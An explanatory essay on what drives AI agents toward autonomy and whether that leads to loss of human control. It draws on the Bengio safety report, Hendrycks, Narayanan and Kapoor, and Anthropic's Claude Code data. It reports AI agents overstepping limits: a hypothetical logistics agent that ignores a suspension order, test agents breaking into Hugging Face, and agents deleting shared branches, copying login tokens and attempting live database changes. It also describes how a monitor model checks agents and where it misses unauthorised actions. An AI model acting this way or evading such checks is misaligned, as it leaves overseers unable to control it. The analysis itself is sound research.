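# What pushes AI systems toward greater autonomy, and whether it leads to loss of control

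## What autonomy and loss of control mean

The autonomy of an AI system is the degree to which it chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving them. A chatbot that drafts an email for someone to check and send has very little autonomy. Software that reads an inbox, writes the replies and sends them overnight has much more, though both may use the same language model. In recent years, software companies, taxi operators, armed forces and AI laboratories have handed AI systems decisions that a person used to make or approve one at a time.

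People who expect this to continue usually point to three pressures. Competition rewards companies whose products finish more work with less human attention. Militaries want weapons that keep working when operators lose their radio link or cannot react fast enough. Supervision is also expensive and tedious, so people who must approve every step are tempted to approve without looking or to remove the approval requirement.

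The questions are whether these pressures will keep pushing AI systems towards autonomy, how far that is likely to go, and whether it will end with people losing control. Answering any of them requires clear terms, because writers use "agent", "autonomy" and "loss of control" to mean quite different things.

### Agents

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, sending messages or controlling a machine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build one. They take a general-purpose model of the sort that powers a chatbot and add software, called scaffolding, that connects it to a memory, a web browser or a computer's controls. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model makes a plan, takes a step with one of its tools, reads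 the result and plans again.

No agreed line separates agents from other software. A workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats agency as a matter of degree. In its account, a system is more agentic if it pursues more complex goals in more complex environments, plans and adapts independently, and acts directly. Software that can hack into a computer by itself is therefore more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites an older and much broader textbook definition, under which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. That definition also covers driverless taxis and self-steering drones.

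### Ability, permission and reliability

An agent's abilities, permissions and reliability are separate, but people often confuse them when they argue about autonomy.

Most tests measure ability, or capability, which is whether a system can complete a given task. Permission is what somebody decides to let the system do. Latitude here means the autonomy people actually grant a system, which may be much less than it could handle, or more. Feng and his co-authors, who regard autonomy as a design choice, point out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a fairly weak one can run unattended on simple, well-defined jobs. Their example is a program whose only tool is a calculator, but which works through large volumes of sums in the background with nobody checking.

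Permission also differs from access. Bengio and colleagues list them separately among the features of a deployment that affect its risk. Access means the channels and resources through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, while permissions are its authorisations to take particular actions. An agent told to stay offline on a machine with a working connection has access without permission, so whether it stays offline depends on the agent.

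That is partly a matter of reliability, the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. An agent that completes a task in half its attempts is in a sense capable of it, but too unreliable to do it unsupervised. Failures also do more harm when agents commit them, since people have fewer chances to step in first, and where several agents work together, one agent's error can spread to the others. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that no combination of methods yet ensured the reliability that critical uses require. A UN scientific panel's preliminary report, quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions.

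The three can change independently. For example, a manager can give an agent the company's payment details on its first day, whatever its error rate.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang sort agents into five levels by the role that remains for the user, and they illustrate every level with the same research task. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate the same desktop computer as the user. Its model and tools are the same at every level, and only the division of work between user and agent changes.

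At level 1 the user is an **operator**. She decides to start with a web search, and the agent suggests search terms. She reads the reports and can ask the agent to summarize any of them. When she downloads a dataset and opens a code editor, the agent offers to complete her lines of code. She does all the planning, and the agent carries out only what she has asked for or approved.

At level 2 she is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. The agent then reads and summarises reports while she handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. When it meets a paywall, it notifies her, and she tells it to skip the article. She can take over its work at any moment, for example if it starts inventing references.

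At level 3, the user is a **consultant**. The agent plans and executes over long stretches and asks her for preferences and expert knowledge. She might tell it to hold off on the numbers until she has seen its research questions, and it will change the plan accordingly. She can pause it, comment on its findings and send work back, but she may no longer be able to take over the task herself.

At level 4, the user is an **approver**, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs approval for an action. She can specify beforehand which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login page. When writing a report, the agent shows its plan without inviting comments, chooses its own datasets, and stops to request a password or to confirm that the report should be a casual document in bullet points. A level 3 agent might have asked her what kind of report she wanted, whereas the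 level 4 agent proposes one for her to accept or reject.

At level 5 she is an **observer**. She submits the request and receives a finished report with data analysis and charts. If the agent hits an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around it. She can read a log of its activity, but she can control it only with an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

The scale describes a working arrangement, and taken alone it is a poor guide to danger. A level 5 agent inside a sealed simulation may harm nobody. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also compares an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a single approval from its user, and concludes that the risks are similar if the approval comes easily. Judging human control also requires checking whether people are involved, because the "user" in this scheme can be another AI system. An agent that consults a second agent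 at every turn would count as level 3 even though no person had decided anything.

An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to define. The paper proposes running the agent on a set of tasks without help and assigning it level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. If it falls short, testers add approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. This is a sensible experiment, but it measures the least supervision the agent needs to pass. That seems closer to capability than to how much freedom the agent is given, so it fits poorly with the paper's claim that autonomy and capability are separate.

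### Humans in, on and out of the loop

An older set of phrases describes where the person stands. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action before the system executes it. With a human *on* the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is *out of* the loop when no person is placed to intervene in time. Somebody may still have built the system, switched it on and chosen its goal. (An autonomous weapon, roughly one that can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator, may or may not have a person watching it.)

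The phrases do not correspond exactly to the five levels. The level 4 user is in the loop for the actions on her list and, at most, on the loop for everything else. The level 5 user is on the loop as long as she follows the log and can reach the switch before a mistake takes effect. If she goes to lunch, or if the agent works faster than she can read, she is out of the loop, even though the software has not changed.

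A formal right of approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone is exercising judgement. Feng and his colleagues worry about rubber-stamping at level 4, where a user who has stopped paying attention may approve things she didn't mean to. A randomised experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues gives this concern some support. In it, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Annotation is low-stakes, and people may well check a bank transfer more carefully. But the finding about effort suggests a risk in any workflow where rejecting a suggestion takes much more work than approving it.

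### Loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common and clear definition of "loss of control" in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. It also shows why this gap matters in practice, since California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly. In their scenarios, AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". They explicitly exclude ordinary cases in which a system does something its developer did not want. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN General Assembly's panel of 40 independent experts, used a broader definition in its September 2026 brief. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors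 for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the term covers any situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has similar wording but also includes the ability to modify a model.

The difference between these definitions explains some of the disagreement about recent events. An incident that engineers end after two days does not count as loss of control under the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it may count under the panel's. In a November 2026 feature, the Hindustan Times quoted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of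 AI*, an opinion piece about defence, distinguishes between a wrong recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed attempt to intervene, and a system that nobody can bring back under control. It places the test incidents it discusses among the less serious categories. The panel's definition, under which loss of control can be partial, temporary or lasting, is more useful for comparing cases, provided one always states how much control people lost and for how long.

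Loss of control can also come about in two ways. In a sudden loss, a system acts against its instructions and people cannot stop it in time. The Eurasia Review piece describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator discovers bad data and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen acknowledges the order, but a subordinate software agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely. This is a loss of control whether or not the system meant to defy anyone, because the operator's order did not stop it in time.

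Bengio and colleagues name three requirements for the most severe loss of control: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they thought that current systems fell short on capability. By September Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, was saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system when OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The panel's page on its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is more cautious, describing the incident as a warning of "one possible route" to losing control and giving no probability or date for a severe case.

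People can lose control gradually without any AI system disobeying them, by handing over decisions, each time for a decent reason, until they can no longer take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this "passively ceding control" and counts it as loss of control, alongside cases where systems actively undermine the measures meant to contain them. Bengio and colleagues similarly define passive loss as over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions of society, though their chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind.

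Evidence for the gradual route is thinner and covers only its early steps. Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after working with it for several months. This is a modest decline in one skill, but it matters for whether a handover can be undone, because a hospital that wanted to take the decision back would need that skill. Testing a stop button would not reveal this problem, since the system may stop at once and leave people unable to do its work. The Eurasia Review piece therefore calls for defence programmes to demonstrate, under stress, that their operators can carry on essential functions with the AI switched off.

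## The argument that competition forces autonomy, and the case against it

People may hand decisions to AI systems simply because each handover suits them. A stronger claim is that they will do so against their own better judgement, because rivals who have already done it leave them little choice. For companies, the argument runs as follows:

1. Letting an AI system act without approval saves time or money, since nobody has to pay a reviewer or wait for one.
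2. A company that grants its systems this latitude can undercut or outpace companies that do not.
3. Those companies lose business until they grant it too, or they close.
4. Human oversight shrinks across the industry, even if every company would have preferred that all of them keep it.

The fourth step separates this from ordinary automation. Few people would object if companies stopped reviewing an AI system's work because it no longer needed review. The worry is that companies will stop reviewing the work knowing that it still needs it.

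Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the argument through a story he labels hypothetical. At first, people check the AI's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, managers drop the checks for efficiency. A company that has spent a year giving its AI detailed briefs for targeted advertisements finds it quicker to ask for a whole new campaign. The AI does such open-ended jobs better with a bank account, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire, so the company grants it those too. Companies and countries that resist giving AIs this much autonomy lose out to less cautious competitors.

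Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, expects natural selection to favour "selfish" AI agents, meaning agents whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions, since developers build different agents, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, applies the term "selfish" even to an AI that puts people out of work without knowing what a human is. In Hendrycks's main example, one agent has orders never to break the law and another has orders not to get caught breaking it. The second will generally do better because it has more options.

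The three conditions are easy to meet, but they don't determine which traits selection will favour. Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, the web browser, supports a less gloomy conclusion than his. Internet Explorer lost to Chrome despite Microsoft's monopoly, partly because users found it slow, unstable and insecure. If buyers can tell a reckless agent from a careful one, competition may reward the careful one. Hendrycks also allows that coordination could prevent the competitive struggle, though he thinks it would have to be unprecedented.

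In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems are selfish. They observe that economies and states serve people tolerably well in large part because they depend on people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaces human labour, companies and governments will need people less, and people will have less money and leverage to influence them.

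Competition is one of four incentives to replace people with AI that Kulveit and his co-authors describe. A second is that companies can copy a trained AI system but not a trained employee. A third is that employers must meet minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions for people, but face few equivalent costs for software. The fourth is that once people expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in learning to do it themselves, which makes AI more likely to take it over. In the milder outcome they describe, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but no longer steer the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable.

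People would presumably notice this and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the means of stopping it are under the same pressure, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on influencing policy and public opinion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection matters a good deal for the full scenario, which requires AI that can outdo people at nearly all cognitive work. The four steps above require much less, because a company can gain from dropping review of a fairly limited system if the savings exceed what it has to pay for the mistakes.

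### Two firms and the cost of dropping review

An invented example shows how the trap works. Two firms sell the same AI service, and each decides whether to keep employees reviewing what its system does. The table gives one firm's profit in each situation, first when firms pay nothing for the harm their systems cause, then when any firm that drops review must pay 2.

| This firm | Its rival | Profit without liability | Profit with liability |
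|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps review | Keeps review | 3 | 3 |
| Drops review | Keeps review | 4 | 2 |
| Keeps review | Drops review | 1 | 1 |
| Drops review | Drops review | 2 | 0 |

Without liability, if the rival keeps review, the firm earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm earns 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Dropping review is better whatever the rival does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. Both firms therefore drop it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it. If only one firm then restored review, its earnings would fall from 2 to 1.

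The liability charge reverses this. If the rival keeps review, the firm now earns 3 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. If the rival drops review, the firm earns 1 by keeping it and nothing by dropping it. Keeping review is now the better choice whatever the rival does, even if the managers are not conscientious and do not trust each other.

In this example, a firm gains 1 by dropping review, so any expected charge above 1 would be enough to make it keep review. But if injured customers could prove the cause of their losses only a quarter of the time, the expected charge would fall from 2 to 0.5, and both firms would drop review again.

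The competition argument holds only if the losses from failure fall largely on others, such as customers, bystanders or the public. A firm that bears the losses from its own failures has a commercial reason to keep review for as long as the review prevents more loss than it costs.

### When losing is as bad as failing

That conclusion has an exception, which a model of a winner-takes-all race brings out. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to speed up by skimping on safety. The model has four main variables:

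- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

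The Nash equilibrium is the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. It is simplest to calculate when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers *s* by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the risk of disaster also rises by *ε* in the one case in *n* in which the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that fraction exceeds 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

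Adding teams therefore reduces safety. With *µ* at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts the risk for five teams to 20%, which is why the paper recommends building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

More information also tends to raise the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Putting the same values (*µ* = 2, *e* = 1) into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

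| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. When teams know only their own capability, adding more teams can lower the risk, because weak teams are the ones that take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. When enmity and *µ* are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

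In the two-firm example, making firms pay for failure was enough to restore review. In the race, the winning team suffers from any disaster it causes, but teams may still risk one because, at maximum enmity, losing the race is just as bad. Similarly, the threat of a fine may do little to restrain a company that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind.

How far this applies to everyday use of AI agents depends on how much a company loses by coming second. The model assumes a single prize, but the second-best seller of accounting software still has customers. As enmity approaches zero, the formula above gives complete safety. The race to build the most advanced models may be closer to the single-prize assumption, at least as its participants see it, though nobody has measured *e* or *µ* for a real company.

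### Whether companies pay for their failures

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that ordinary economic and legal pressures will keep people in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies race to cut corners on safety. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines in the United States did so when they could leave others to bear the cost of accidents. They say the races ended once regulation made companies bear that cost. They expect the same to happen with AI, industry by industry, and cite driverless cars, where the companies with laxer safety practices have mostly done worse commercially.

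They also think that adoption is slow wherever errors are costly. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, in areas such as criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had drawn on diagnoses that doctors had already made. This failure gives hospitals a good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't support the claim that they are, since they were already using the tool and it was sending physicians false alerts.

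Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as a counterexample. Researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms cause, so companies seldom face liability for it. Competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely on such algorithms more heavily, and regulators were slow to act. This corresponds to the two-firm example with a liability charge that is rarely imposed. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If they are right, the pressure to drop oversight will be strongest where harm is diffuse or hard to trace.

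They largely agree with their opponents that people will not go on approving each action. When a person has to approve everything a system does, they write, the reviewer usually turns into a rubber stamp or the product loses out to a less safe one. They expect other kinds of control to survive, such as audits, live monitoring, limits on what a system can access and automatic halts. Their example of a halt is the stock market's circuit breakers, which stop trading. These were among the new curbs that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, to which automated high-frequency trading probably contributed. In the terms used earlier, they expect people to move from in the loop to on the loop.

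Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work, because they expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that few real tasks require superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. They predict that human jobs will increasingly consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. Both sides are forecasting. The reactor example supports Narayanan and Kapoor for systems that engineers design as a unit, but it is weaker evidence about thousands of agents from different companies dealing with one another.

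The two sides also describe the law differently. Kulveit and his co-authors wrote in January 2025 that AI systems operated in a "regulatory vacuum" compared with human workers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk industries already have strict rules that apply with or without AI, and that US state legislatures saw 700 AI-related bills in 2024. Both can be right, because a hospital must meet medical rules whatever software it uses, while a marketing firm that replaces its copywriters with an agent may face few rules.

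Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument. They concede that market discipline is little comfort if a careless company is large enough to do enormous damage before it fails. They also concede that the competitive benefits of AI might be so great that the usual patterns no longer hold. They take gradual harms such as inequality and concentrated power very seriously but think them unlikely to threaten human existence.

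Critics have mostly disputed the inference that AI is a "normal" technology because its effects will be slow. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It concludes with a competition argument, that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. The writer Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would affect jobs slowly, but disagreed with them about the dangers, citing the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

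Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They write that their argument about slow adoption applied only to the economy. Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker need not retrain staff, redesign workflows or satisfy a regulator before causing harm. They rely instead on resilience to limit misuse, meaning better defences for hospitals, schools, power grids and other likely targets. They prefer this to restricting which models companies may release, partly because openly downloadable models trail the best ones by only a few months.

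This clarifies and narrows their position. Slow adoption restrains organisations that have something to lose, such as a licence or a reputation, but not people who want to cause damage or don't expect to bear the consequences. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have so far done little to build the resilience they recommend, which they blame on the American federal government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking.

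### Autonomy as a choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design choice. If they are right, it need not rise just because ability does. But this does not refute the competition argument, because both firms in the example above chose freely and still ended up worse off. A developer can build an agent that consults its user at every turn, but customers may not buy it.

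Their paper does suggest a cause of growing autonomy other than competition between sellers. Researchers usually judge agents by benchmarks that score how well the agent completes a task alone. An agent gets no credit for asking a sensible question halfway through, so these benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that don't ask.

Feng and his co-authors propose certificates that cap how autonomously an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy. The body, which might be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a different setting could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

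In the two-firm example, a certificate would change nothing unless it affected profits. It could do that if insurers charged more for uncertified agents, or if the law required certification for certain jobs. But commercial certifiers would be competing for the developers' business and might find it profitable to be lenient.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) rank systems by how much of a program's course the model decides. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels, it chooses which part of the program runs, then which tools to use, then whether to continue. They oppose building any agent at the highest level, which they call fully autonomous, where the model writes and executes its own code beyond constraints set in advance.

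They reviewed research, industry surveys, product descriptions and news reports, and assessed how the risks and benefits change as agents gain autonomy. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but they found that it also increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. They object to agents that write their own code, and security is one reason. Developers who control which code an agent can use can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that nobody foresaw. These judgements are based on reasoning, and the paper has no accident rates to test them against.

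They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people caught the error by comparing separate warning systems. They favour semi-autonomous agents with clear limits on their actions and reliable ways to override them.

Supporters of full autonomy have argued that it could correct for human error, and that an artificial general intelligence, which some of them expect to be fully autonomous, could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system if anyone builds it. They do not explain how a company that keeps control could survive competition with one that gives it up. Their paper is about what developers ought to do, and Hendrycks could accept all of it while still expecting competition to push developers to do the opposite. It may also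 be hard to tell which systems are fully autonomous, because coding agents write and run new code as part of their normal work. Whether one counts as fully autonomous depends on how tight its constraints are and whether they hold.

The paper does report one case of commercial restraint. In early 2025, technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases by themselves, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. That harm would be immediate and easy to trace, so Narayanan and Kapoor's account would predict caution. This case is weak evidence about other uses, where a mistake might take months to surface and nobody could tell whose agent had made it.

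## Coding agents and the decline of step-by-step approval

Programmers use AI agents far more than other workers do, so their habits are the best evidence of how human approval of agents' actions changes in everyday work. A coding agent works inside a programmer's project. If a user asks it why a login page is slow, it reads files, runs commands, edits the code, runs the tests and repeats these steps, sometimes taking hundreds of actions. Most are harmless, such as searching for a word, but a few could delete data, publish confidential code or break a system that customers rely on.

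Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, Claude Code shows the user each command or file change and waits for approval before proceeding. Users who tire of this can click "don't ask again" or write rules that allow certain commands without asking. They can also turn off all approval requests with an option called "dangerously skip permissions".

### Why people stop reading the requests

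Suppose an agent needs approval for 300 actions during a job, and its user spends eight seconds on each. She will spend 40 minutes on approvals, during which the agent will be idle. If she clicks "yes" after one second without reading, the total falls to five minutes. She will rarely notice any difference in the result, because nearly all the actions are harmless.

Claude Code users approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate and gives the resulting fatigue as the reason for building an automatic alternative. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At that rate, the user in the example refuses nine requests out of 300 and spends more than four minutes on approvals for each refusal.

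A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of an agent's requests are safe, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which may mean that they read plans more closely. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different one.

Anthropic paid a research vendor to run a coding experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests.

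Programmers may be more careful with their employer's database than the testers were, since the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. The decline over the session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because testers who met the dangerous command late had no less at stake than those who met it early.

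Inattention makes the 40 minutes of approvals per job less effective. Suppose one job in ten includes a dangerous command. A user who catches all of them spends 400 minutes, or just under seven hours, on approvals for each one she stops. A user who catches 13.6% spends about 49 hours. That might still be worthwhile if the command would have wiped a company's customer records, but for most programming it is a poor use of time.

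### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how users change their supervision as they gain experience. The study uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build their own agents on Claude. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and time each "turn", which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. From the API, the researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message.

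Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did this over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners check each action before the agent takes it and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. This is the shift from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

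That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the figures. People who distrusted the tool may have given up before their 750th session, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The interruption rate is also weak evidence of whether users stop the agent at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not list preventing a dangerous action among the common reasons, though some corrections may have had that purpose.

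The agent provides some of the remaining supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains Claude to ask for clarification and recommends that other developers train their models to do the same. This is useful but depends on the model recognising when it is unsure, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

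Among the API tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on easy tasks but only 67% on hard ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

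These figures are rough. They cover one company's models during a few months in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude assigned the labels, and researchers found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper limit on the involvement visible in the data, although customers might have reviewed the work later without Anthropic knowing. The researchers saw each API action in isolation, so they could not tell how a series of individually harmless actions added up. They also could not always distinguish real actions from tests, so an agent that seemed to be trading cryptocurrency might have been trading in a simulation.

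### The deployment overhang

Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed during the study. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The increase was steady, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. The researchers took this as a sign that it came partly from better models and partly from users learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. They concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap the researchers call a "deployment overhang". If this gap exists, autonomy could keep rising for some time even if models stopped improving, as users let them do more of what they can already do.

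For comparison, Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the 45-minute turn. METR's figure is based on how long a person would need, while the 45 minutes is how long the agent ran, and an agent can do hours of human work in minutes.

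The gap may also exist because users are right to be cautious. At a 50% success rate, someone who hands over a five-hour task is as likely to get a failure as a success, and may need a long time to find out which. METR's tests also had no real-world consequences. In incidents from Anthropic's own records, agents with more freedom than they could handle deleted shared branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database.

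Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the idea that models can already do more than people ask of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar case. All three companies sell AI and would sell more if customers agreed.

What happens when people grant more latitude could help distinguish between the two explanations. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. An overhang would explain this pattern, but the models also improved during those months. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct, in which case latitude was keeping pace with ability.

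The overhang seems most likely to be real for work that people can check easily and undo. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and restore the previous version if it doesn't. Anthropic says trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an agent's output can take considerable effort. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after January. The researchers suspect this was partly because the number of users had doubled, and partly because people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

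### Letting a second model approve

Many Claude Code users had stopped approving individual actions before Anthropic offered a substitute. By June 2026, about half of those who ran it from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

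Anthropic's substitute for step-by-step approval, called auto mode, uses a second AI model to check the agent's actions. Edits inside the project and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. The second model checks most other actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because those could make a bad action seem justified. The agent normally responds to a block by looking for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

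In Anthropic's first test of auto mode, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted something its user had not authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" some proposed changes, for instance, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Auto mode also mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

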